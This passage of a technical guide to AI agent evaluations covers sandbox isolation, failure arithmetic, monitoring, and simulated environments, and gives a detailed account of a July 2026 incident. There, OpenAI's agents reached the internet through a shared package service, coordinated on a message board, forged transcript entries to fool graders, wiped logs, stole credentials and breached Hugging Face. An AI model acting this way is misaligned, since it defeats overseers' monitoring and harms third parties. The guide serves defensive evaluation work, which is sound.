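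An agent can still use an allowed site as a way out of the sandbox. METR acknowledges that limiting the kind of request does not limit what an agent can write in the URL or what the site does in response. Testers can reduce the risk by allowing fewer sites, copying the needed packages into the sandbox beforehand, and keeping real secrets out of it.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege also applies inside the container, but UK AISI warns against relying on an account without administrator rights to contain a hostile model, because a capable model may gain those rights. Testers should therefore assume that the agent may come to control everything inside its container. METR's strict level lets an agent act as administrator but removes most of that role's usual powers.

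The safest way to protect something is to leave it out of the sandbox. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a taxonomy that rates controls from 0 to 4. A rule that a program can ignore, such as a proxy setting, rates 1, while a resource that does not exist inside the sandbox rates 4. METR keeps its model credentials out of the sandbox by having the evaluation program make every call to the model from outside.

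### Boundaries that testers forget

A sandbox may block direct internet access but still let the agent use a service that has it. Docker warns that tool servers, programs that supply agents with extra tools, run outside its sandboxes and sometimes on the host itself. METR recommends treating a search or code-execution tool run by a model's provider as network access. TechRadar reported that the weak point in the July 2026 OpenAI incident was a permitted proxy. Testers therefore need to check what each permitted service can reach, whose credentials it uses and what it will do at the agent's request.

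Even an internal service can reveal more than its purpose requires. In an experiment described in AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the institute cut off all outside access for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, except through internal proxies to language models. It then told the agent to find out how and why it had been deployed. The agent identified the institute and worked out an employee's full name. One request to the model service returned a list of more than a thousand model names, which the agent did not need for its work but used to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research. Each time the institute tried to close the gaps, the agent recovered the same kind of information in a different way.

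Sharing credentials between runs weakens their isolation. Suppose all 300 runs of the office test log in to the same simulated mail server with one password. An assistant could read messages from an earlier run, including that run's mistakes, and a log that records only the account name would not show which run had sent the merger draft. Sharing also makes it harder to restrict some tasks and not others. In METR's system, all tasks in a batch use one token for calling models, so a limit on provider-run tools applies to the whole batch, and testers who want it for only some tasks must launch those separately. Giving each run its own short-lived credential, with access only to that run's data, avoids both problems.

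An agent that can write to a folder on the host may change files that set up later runs and give those runs more access than the testers intended. Inspect therefore blocks writable host folders unless a tester switches on an option whose name begins with "unsafe", and it can copy the input files into each sandbox instead. A shared store of downloaded packages needs similar care, because one run could alter what the next one installs.

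Agents in separate runs can also affect each other outside the sandbox. UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access in some tests, and Paubox, a security vendor that summarised them, reports that one model left public notes for another on the code-hosting site GitHub. METR's sandboxes cannot contact each other directly, but they all share one public internet address. If a website blocks that address because of one agent's behaviour, the site will stop working for every other agent too.

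Contact between runs weakens the statistical evidence as well as the containment. The earlier limit of about 1 per cent on the leak rate assumed 300 independent runs without a leak. If those runs fell into 30 groups of ten, and shared files made the assistant behave identically within each group, the testers would have only 30 independent observations. The 95 per cent upper limit would then be 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 per cent.

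### When layers fail together

Testers usually combine several barriers so that one failure does not let the agent out. Suppose an agent must get past a container, a virtual machine and a network block, and each fails once in 100 runs. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million runs. But if all three depend on one weak service, and its failure disables them all, they fail together once in 100 runs. The second and third layers then add nothing.

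Most real systems lie between these extremes. Let *c* be the chance per run that a shared fault disables every layer, and let *q* be the chance that each layer fails for its own reasons. The chance that all three fail is then

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³.

If a sandbox has three layers that each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared fault defeats all three, the chance of escape is about 1 in 9,900. That is roughly 100 times higher than if the layers failed independently. Making each layer ten times more reliable reduces the chance of three independent failures from one in a million to one in a billion, but the chance of escape barely changes because most of it comes from the shared fault, so testers would do better to find that fault.

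The shared part is often the software that manages the sandboxes. METR acknowledges that its evaluation program, if compromised, could still change the network rules for its own sandboxes. UK AISI's concern that an agent could attack Inspect through the output it sends back is similarly serious because Inspect controls the sandbox from outside. METR checks each sandbox's settings in the evaluation program and again in the cluster just before a container starts. It counts only the second check as a security control because it assumes that a task's code could bypass the first.

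The arithmetic also applies only if the agent must get through every barrier. If the container, the network and a tool server each offer a separate way out, one failure is enough for it to escape. With three independent exits, each open in one run in 100, the chance that at least one is open is about 3 per cent (1 − 0.99³). The advice in the taxonomy that TechRadar describes is to combine products and take the highest score for each kind of protection. That is reasonable for two barriers on the same route if adding one does not weaken the other, but a strong network block does not make up for an exposed credential on another route.

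Small chances become important when testers run agents in large numbers. If containment fails with probability 1 in 100,000 in each independent run, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the failure rate per run would have to be about 1 in 10 million. Tan and colleagues report that Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes every day to train agents. At 1 failure in 100,000 runs, a million runs a day would produce ten failures a day on average.

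Evaluators cannot establish very low failure rates for a sandbox boundary just by counting successful runs. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million. Evaluators therefore have to judge a boundary mainly by its design and use testing to look for mistakes in that design.

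The independence assumption is also weaker for deliberate attacks than for accidents. An agent that can defeat one layer is more likely than average to be able to defeat the next. If many copies of the same agent face the same flaw, they may all find it. A rate of 1 in 100,000 measured with an older model, or with agents that were not trying to escape, could be far too low for a newer model that is trying to escape.

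### Checking that the boundary works

Before a sensitive run, METR advises testers to read the final settings that the platform, Hawk, will apply and compare them with the access they meant to grant, because other settings may override the original task file. METR acknowledges that Hawk does not yet test the isolation boundary automatically before a run. It also recommends one small run before a large batch. If a site that testers meant to permit is missing from the list of permitted sites, the connection fails during the run, and a tester could mistake this for a failure by the agent.

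Testers should also try to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a vendor's guide, suggests requesting a harmless public page that the sandbox should block. It advises trying both the site's name and its numerical address, because a filter may block web traffic but let name lookups out. One failed request is weak evidence of isolation, because the site might be down. Testers should therefore make the same request from a machine that has internet access, then confirm from inside the sandbox that the permitted services work. Each task can have its own network settings, so testers need to repeat these checks before each run or build them into its launch.

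Checks of the host boundary are harder to interpret. METR warns that gVisor can look less secure from the inside than an ordinary container, because some of its simulated interfaces appear open. Writing to these interfaces does not affect the host, so METR tells evaluators to judge an escape test by whether the agent reached the host, not by how dangerous an interface looks.

SandboxEscapeBench, released by the University of Oxford and UK AISI in March 2026, tests whether agents can break out of containers with known weaknesses that were introduced deliberately. In the first results, no model solved the hardest tasks. Marchand and colleagues later added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every task at least once in five attempts. The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, compared with 2.5 million for the earlier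 ones, so the gain does not come from the model alone. The result also doesn't show that Mythos Preview can escape a well-configured container with current security updates.

Each container ran inside a virtual machine, which protected the host during the test. The text that the agent had to retrieve was stored in the virtual machine's own files, so an agent that escaped the container could complete the task while the hypervisor still separated it from the machine running Inspect. However, the virtual machine did not protect the outside world, because the agents had an internet connection. Attacks on the hypervisor were outside the benchmark's scope.

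During development, models found four unintended ways to complete the tasks, two of which relied on default login details the testers left in the virtual machine. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* cites one such discovery as an example of how easily gaps appear even when security-conscious teams design the setup. The testers changed the login settings and checked the transcripts of successful escapes to confirm that the agents had used the intended weakness.

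Testers also have to repeat boundary tests as systems change. In July 2026, AISI published a case study in which its engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its research platform. A software update, a new tool or an extra permitted site is a reason to test again. A new model or a higher token limit is also a reason, even if the sandbox hasn't changed, because Marchand and colleagues found that agents escaped more often when they could use more tokens.

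## Monitoring and stopping a run: the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Boundary tests never find every flaw, so testers also have to notice when an agent is getting past the boundary and stop it before it does harm. They need a record of the agent's actions, someone or something that reads the record during the run, and a person with the authority and technical means to end it. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's security evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks, and its staff had identified part of what was happening.

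### What to record and where to keep it

A transcript shows only what passed between the model and its harness in one run. If the office assistant writes a script that contacts an outside server, the transcript may show only the command that started the script, while a log kept at the edge of the network would show the connection. If assistants in separate runs leave each other messages on a shared mail server, each transcript may look only slightly odd, and the pattern becomes obvious only in the server's log. Testers therefore need records from the network and from every shared service, marked with the run and time of each action so that they can compare them.

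The agent must not be able to falsify these records, and storing them on another machine only partly prevents that. Inspect, for instance, keeps its transcript outside the container, but the command results it records come from inside. An agent that controls its container can replace the program that runs commands with one that returns false results, so the transcript can be false even if nobody has tampered with it.

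Some agents forged parts of their transcripts during the OpenAI incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. At least 96 of them, or roughly 7 per cent, displayed a different command from the one the agent had run. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. All the forgeries found were small tests, but the investigators acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones.

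In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that no manipulation attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. In any case, the agents had to take steps that appeared in the transcript to set up a forgery. A monitor could catch those steps by reading the whole run, but would miss them if it checked only the final answer.

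Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because container resets wiped recent entries. Some agents tried to trigger a reset in order to wipe them. To measure the gap, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the service that the agents had used to communicate and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on that service. They could check this only because they had a record of the messages separate from the transcripts. Testers can avoid much of the loss by having a program outside the container copy each action, as it happens, to storage that accepts additions but no changes.

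### Who reads the record and who can stop the run

Let *D* be the time from the first visible sign of trouble to an alert, *J* the time staff take to judge the alert, *S* the time it takes to stop the run, and *H* the time from the first sign to the harm. Monitoring prevents the harm only if

*D* + *J* + *S* < *H*.

Suppose the office assistant starts looking for a way around the mail filter at 9:00 and would find one at 11:00, so *H* is 120 minutes. If the alert comes after 10 minutes and a shutdown takes 5, the staff have 105 minutes to decide whether to stop the run. But if only the head of the department may stop it, and she is in a meeting until noon, the assistant will get around the filter despite the alert.

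In a large company, one team may notice strange behaviour, another may understand it and a third may control the machines. An alert therefore has to reach someone who can act on it. That person should not be the one who most needs the test result, because stopping a run wastes computing time and delays the work. The company also needs a rule for unclear cases. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, it would pause the run until somebody establishes that continuing is safe.

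Unclear cases are common in security tests because the agents are supposed to attack something. Scanning a network for open services is normal when the agent's assigned target is on that network, but a warning sign when the network is the company's own. A monitor needs information about the task's scope to distinguish the two.

### From the first notes to the breach

ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the incident, measures whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal package service that could reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence, with times in UTC.

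| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training runs left notes for one another in the package service, then used it to reach the internet | Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service | A security tool raised an alert on 27 June; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
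| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents put the service out of action late on 4 July | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and withdrew the shared credential; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Agents reached the internet again, set up a new message board and found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed | OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations |
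| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A security alert came at 12:03; responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, informed Hugging Face and told the public |

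The May observation did not reach the leaders responsible for the July response, who OpenAI says were unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the outage as a case of a compromised server and repaired the server. The repair also happened to clear the board, but it made the agents no less likely to build another one.

The decision of 27 June is harder to explain by a lack of information. The responders traced the network-scanning alert to agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. Scanning alone might have been an innocent part of a hacking test, but the package service was not one of the test's targets. The breach came two weeks later. Some responders therefore knew about the message board in June, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July were not aware of it.

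After the runs resumed on 7 July, the repaired boundary lasted only a few hours. The earliest runs in the METR and Redwood data began at about 21:00 that day, and OpenAI dates the first successful connection to an outside site to 00:06 on 8 July. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents found others. A trial with a few closely watched agents might have revealed those other routes before the company launched tens of thousands.

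About 76 hours passed between that connection and the first theft of secrets from a Hugging Face server. That would have given staff ample time to assess an alert and stop the runs, but no alert led them to do so. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

After an alert on 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping runs, which was slow given how quickly the agents acted. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a host machine. An agent with such credentials may be able to interfere with the monitor, so agents should never have access to them.

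After deciding to stop, OpenAI still needed time to find everything it had to shut down. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the main model's family were shut down, but on 29 July they found another version and shut it down. A developer cannot reliably stop a model without an up-to-date list of where copies of it are running.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had overlooked some warnings and failed to act on others. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says that they "should have".

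### What METR and Redwood Research could establish

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

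Once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined it. This percentage can't be generalised to all of OpenAI's agents, because most of the tens of thousands the company launched never used the board, and those that did had often been looking for a way around their task.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received the transcripts and a copy of the message board, but could not query the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators state that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting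 and redaction decisions.

The investigators needed the free access because nobody could have read so much material in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to catch, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators could not rule out that the agents had deliberately deceived them. The counts of agents and messages, which the investigators could check against the board, are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why particular agents acted as they did.

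The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators' remit excluded OpenAI's investigation, safeguards and planned remedies. They could not examine the May observation or the 19 July response, and they did not assess the decision to let the June run continue. The public account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI.

### Would chain-of-thought monitoring have caught it?

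A chain-of-thought monitor is a program, usually another model, that looks for signs of trouble in an agent's actions and in the reasoning it writes out before acting (its chain of thought). OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said it closely monitored only the "highest risk workloads". That category did not include persistent agents that were attempting cyberattacks with their safeguards switched off.

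OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that even agents intent on forging their transcripts did not try to disguise their reasoning.

The estimate is still retrospective. OpenAI says it used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitoring better at detecting this kind of behaviour. A monitor adjusted to one incident will probably do better on that incident than on the next. The estimate also covers only *D*, the time to an alert, and on 27 June the run continued after an alert reached staff.

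A monitor that watched 30,000 runs and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 would page staff 30 times. At half an hour each, these false alarms would take 15 hours to check, and people who receive many of them may start to dismiss alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate usually means missing more real incidents, so a claim that a monitor would have caught one incident is incomplete without the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

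### The 30-minute rule and other changes

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the main changes on 18 August, after a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

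The rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. In principle, it would also have paused the July run in time. If the two consecutive half-hours had started at the 12:03 alert on 19 July, the pause would have come at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. However, this assumes that OpenAI would have classed the alert as severe, and the alert came from a different kind of monitor.

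The weak point is how staff classify alerts. If they regard network scanning as normal in a hacking test, they could call a genuine alert a false positive and let the run continue. In response, the technical report describes OpenAI's plan to define which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, and to specify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. In August the company was still developing a tool to halt evaluations by model, workload or task, and another to end a run automatically when paged staff do not respond.

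OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it requires monitoring of all tool use. A capability threshold has the same weakness as isolation matched to expected capability, because OpenAI must judge a model's capability correctly before it knows whether to monitor the model.

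OpenAI says monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored half of its model use, for example, monitoring would add about 10 per cent to the computing power used to run all its models.

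OpenAI also now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that could offer a way around these controls.

### The September pause and after

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI barred internet access.

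OpenAI prepared this restart more thoroughly than the one on 7 July. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments, and tests in which the company's strongest models attacked the new boundaries. The models escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across runs that should have been isolated. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before training resumed.

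The company also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is limited, because much of what the agents did in July was not trivial. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

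### A poor sandbox, a capable model or misaligned agents

People who blame the sandbox can point to failures that took no special skill to exploit. OpenAI gave its agents a shared credential for the package service, which they used to build the first message board without exploiting any vulnerability. The agents could also reach the internet through this service. On 19 July, agents took over a host machine through a flaw that was already public. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

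Delangue has an interest in directing attention to OpenAI, because the agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. The chief executive of Coder, who wrote in TechRadar that the permitted proxy was the weak point, has a commercial interest, since his company sells development environments. These interests don't make the criticism wrong, and most of the evidence for it comes from OpenAI's own report.

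OpenAI puts more weight on the models' ability. It says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, and that the agents got out by combining several previously unknown flaws. The agents also broke into production systems OpenAI had not built. At Hugging Face, they went from running code in one part of the system to administrative control across several clusters in under 13 hours. The escapes by OpenAI's own agents in its autumn tests also suggest that strong models can find flaws in hardened environments.

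But designers should expect a large, complicated service to contain unknown flaws. These flaws gave the agents a route to the internet because OpenAI had given them access to a service connected to it. The company also benefits commercially from this explanation, which makes its models look formidable and its engineers unlucky. OpenAI sells AI, and its report recommends that organisations use more of it for defence.

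The case for misalignment, meaning that the agents pursued goals their developers did not intend, is based on the agents' reasoning. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined the attack anyway. One reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. A few refused to take part. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

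The conditions clearly affected the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents, many were stuck on tasks that no model had ever solved, and the company later found that its production harness and instructions could reduce such behaviour more than a hundredfold. The agents' conduct was still dangerous, but it may be weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this explanation, which lets it attribute most of the harm to a research model that it never meant to sell, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. METR and Redwood Research, for their part, specialise in studying misaligned behaviour.

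The three explanations are compatible. A weaker model would probably have failed to get out, a better-behaved one would not have tried, and a sandbox without the connected service would not have had the route the agents used. But test designers are trying to find out how capable and well behaved an agent is, so they need a sandbox that is safe even if the agent is capable and badly behaved. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July also point to OpenAI's design and procedures, because staff did not need to know about any undiscovered flaw to stop the first run or watch the restarted ones more closely.

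## Realism and how it is built

The agents in the July incident had short, generic instructions, and some were allowed far more reasoning than any customer gets. Their conduct is therefore poor evidence of how often the same models would act similarly in a customer's office. Estimating that rate requires a sandbox that resembles the office, which it can do in some respects but not others.

### Three things called realism

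An environment can look real, with believable names, documents and web pages. It can also respond as a real system would, so mail to a wrong address bounces and a locked file stays locked. A test can also match actual use, with the tasks, harness, permissions and safeguards that the company plans for deployment.

Suppose the office assistant's testers copy the company's letterheads and invoices, but write a payment tool that returns "payment sent" for every request. The simulated office then looks realistic but doesn't respond as a real one would. If the assistant pays an invoice twice, the tool accepts both payments, whereas a real bank might question the second and give the assistant a chance to notice its mistake. The test would then overstate the harm. It could also understate harm, because an assistant whose payments never fail has no reason to try a risky workaround.

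Another team might install the company's actual mail and accounting software, but call the firm Test Company 1 and fill the inbox with messages from "user1" and "user2". Every tool responds correctly, so the test is good evidence of whether the assistant can reconcile the accounts. But the model may infer from the placeholder names that nothing is at stake, which makes the test poor evidence of whether the assistant would leak the merger draft.

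A third team could fix both problems and still measure the error rate of an assistant that the company will never use. The company plans to give its assistant a restricted account and two pages of rules, and to have a manager approve any payment above £500. The team might instead test it with an administrator's account, one line of instructions and no payment limit.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that automatically generates safety tests for agents, reports that its simulated environments cannot fully reproduce the ambiguity of real settings, the unreliability of real tools, or the tension in real work between finishing a task and respecting a safety constraint. More realistic surface details, such as better graphics or more convincing names, would not fix these gaps.

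### Working copies of websites and desktops

One way to get realistic responses is to run real software, or a working copy of it, inside the sandbox. WebArena (2023) gave web agents reproducible versions of everyday websites, and OSWorld (2024) put agents on a real desktop operating system with ordinary programs. Most of their tasks were short; the median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes.

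*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Its developers build a task roughly as follows.

1. An annotator learns a type of work from tutorials, documentation and the software itself, then drafts a task, such as filing a travel-expense claim.
2. The team rebuilds the websites that the task needs and sets their starting state. The benchmark has 31 such sites, including email, a bank and team chat.
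3. The team fills the accounts and folders with documents, adapted from real ones where possible, and makes the names, dates and amounts agree.
4. For some tasks, the team schedules messages to arrive while the agent is working, or adds a simulated user who can answer questions.
5. A coding agent writes tests of the scoring, two people complete the task by hand, and several AI agents attempt it. The team revises or removes tasks that prove ambiguous or impossible.

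Copies avoid several problems with live websites, which change their layout, block automated visitors and keep a history that testers cannot restore.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 per cent on a revised version of the original OSWorld but completed only 20.6 per cent of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Both benchmarks use real desktops and real programs, so most of the gap probably comes from the tasks. The original looked and responded realistically, but its two-minute tasks were a poor sample of office work. The new score is also biased, because the developers chose tasks with known difficulties, such as documents that conflict or information the agent has to infer. *OSWorld 2.0* also counts a task as complete only if the agent satisfies every one of its roughly 27 checkpoints. With partial credit, the same model scored 54.8 per cent.

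The tasks also depend on how the annotators understand the work. About 90 per cent of them came from a small group trained by the project. Interviews with people who do the jobs produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely, while tasks proposed by a language model often had unrealistic documents and strung together unrelated operations.

A copy of an application can also offer shortcuts that the original lacks. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden information from the applications in about 14 per cent. A real bank, for example, might keep that information on a server the agent could not reach. *OSWorld 2.0* acknowledges that agents may learn to exploit quirks of self-hosted sites.

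Real software can produce consequences that no tester scripted. In one audio-editing task, the agent noticed that the machine had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk. A simulated file system would have shown this only if somebody had thought to model disk space. In another task, an agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site, including a file that contained a secret key.

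### Tools imitated by a language model

Building a working copy of every tool takes a long time, so ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023) uses a language model to simulate the tools instead. If the office assistant were tested this way, a tool call would go through these steps.

1. The testers write a description of each tool, stating what it does, what inputs it takes and what it returns. They don't write the tool itself.
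2. The assistant requests an action, such as searching the mail for the cleaning company's latest invoice.
3. A second language model, the emulator, reads the tool's description, the request and the run so far, and writes the reply that a real mail search might have given.
4. The assistant receives the reply as if a real tool had produced it, and chooses its next action.
5. When the run is over, another model reads the transcript and judges whether the assistant did anything dangerous.

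This lets testers test agents in many situations with little effort. *Breaking Agents* (2024), which used the emulator to study attacks that make agents malfunction, reports that it has 144 test cases, 36 toolkits and more than 300 tools. The user's requests in these cases are harmless but omit important details. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which tested whether agents become safer when they can quit a task, explains that ToolEmu also has an adversarial emulator that invents circumstances likely to make the agent fail. For example, if a user asks the office assistant to pay "the cleaners", this emulator might return two cleaning companies with similar names.

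Ruan and colleagues had people check the failures that ToolEmu found, and concluded that 68.8 per cent would be valid failures in the real world. *Breaking Agents* gives one reason the rest would not be: real tools may have safety precautions that the emulator leaves out. The human check also covers only the failures ToolEmu reported, so it doesn't show how many real failures the emulator would miss. The adversarial emulator is designed to find failures, so its failure rate is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. It is mainly useful for finding situations worth testing again with real software.

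A language model acting as the emulator also has no actual inbox or bank balance to consult, so it has to keep track of both from the text of the run. If the assistant deletes a message at step 5 and the emulator returns it at step 30, the assistant is in a situation that could not arise in a real office.

Later systems use ordinary code for part of the work. In *SynthTools* (2025), a program checks that the requested tool exists and that its inputs have the right form, and a model replies only to valid requests. Another model filters out tools whose descriptions tend to cause errors. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) reduces the cost by using a free model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. This model writes the tool's reply and rates the agent's request as −1, 0 or 1. If it gets the tool's behavior wrong, the reply and the rating may share the same mistake.

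Developers can also write a simulator from observations of the real tool. *MCP-Persona* (2026) does this for personal and workplace applications, and compares its simulated tools against 50 real interactions with the workplace app Lark, half of which had failed. Simulators based only on the documentation produced generic error messages, while the real service returned specific codes. Observing the real tools roughly tripled the similarity between the simulated and real wording. Accurate errors matter because agents use them to decide what to try next. An assistant may ask a manager for access after reading "permission denied", but try again after reading "something went wrong". Even with similar wording, a simulated tool may not fail on the same occasions as the real one.

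### Mock services with fixed replies

A mock service answers requests with replies that the testers wrote beforehand. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) used mock services in *OpenSkillRisk* to test how agents handle third-party skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to extend what an agent can do. They collected 175,891 skills from two public marketplaces and narrowed them down to 263 risky ones, of which 139 were malicious and 124 were dangerous only in some circumstances.

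The skills are real, and each comes with an ordinary task and a small simulated workspace, including a home folder with fake passwords in the correct format. Whenever the agent calls an outside service, changes a database or deploys software, a local program gives a fixed reply and records the request, so nothing reaches a real server. If the office assistant ran a skill that uploaded the company's supplier list, the program would report a successful upload and record what the assistant had tried to send.

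Even the safest combinations of model and harness took an unsafe action in about 17 per cent of tasks. This figure does not estimate how often downloaded skills cause harm, because Liu and colleagues selected risky skills, ran each task with a standard agent and revised tasks that did not bring out the intended risk. The test therefore represents the skills themselves more realistically than how often they occur.

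Fixed replies also work only for requests the testers anticipated. If the assistant checks whether the upload arrived, and nobody wrote a reply to that request, it may get an error that would not occur on a real server. A mock can also accept requests that a real system would reject. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of how safely models call tools in different languages, counted 1,602 file deletions across 16,822 simulated cases, but some of its mock tools record an attempt without checking that the target exists. An attempt to delete a file is evidence of the model's propensity to do so, whether or not the file exists. It is weak evidence of how much damage the model would have done, and *Lumen-bench* warns readers not to treat the counts as real harm.

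### Simulated companies and users

A simulated company needs documents that agree with one another. If the merger draft names a lawyer, her messages should be in the inbox and her meetings in the calendar. If the testers accidentally date an invoice before the supplier's contract began, the assistant may suspect fraud and refuse to pay. The testers may then record this as excessive caution, when the assistant had noticed their mistake.

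The people in the company are harder to simulate. In tau-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, a language model plays the customer while an agent applies the company's policy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and complained less when things went wrong, and many of them rated the agent more favourably than the people did. An office assistant tested with such polite colleagues may never meet an impatient manager who demands that it send a file immediately.

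*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on tau-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

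*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports the following success rates on tau2-bench, a later version of tau-bench in which the user can also act on the shared system. The adjusted rate leaves out failures that the paper attributes to the user or the environment.

| Who plays the user | Agent's success rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 61% | 75% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 70% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 53% |
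| UserLM, a model made to imitate users | 22% | 70% |

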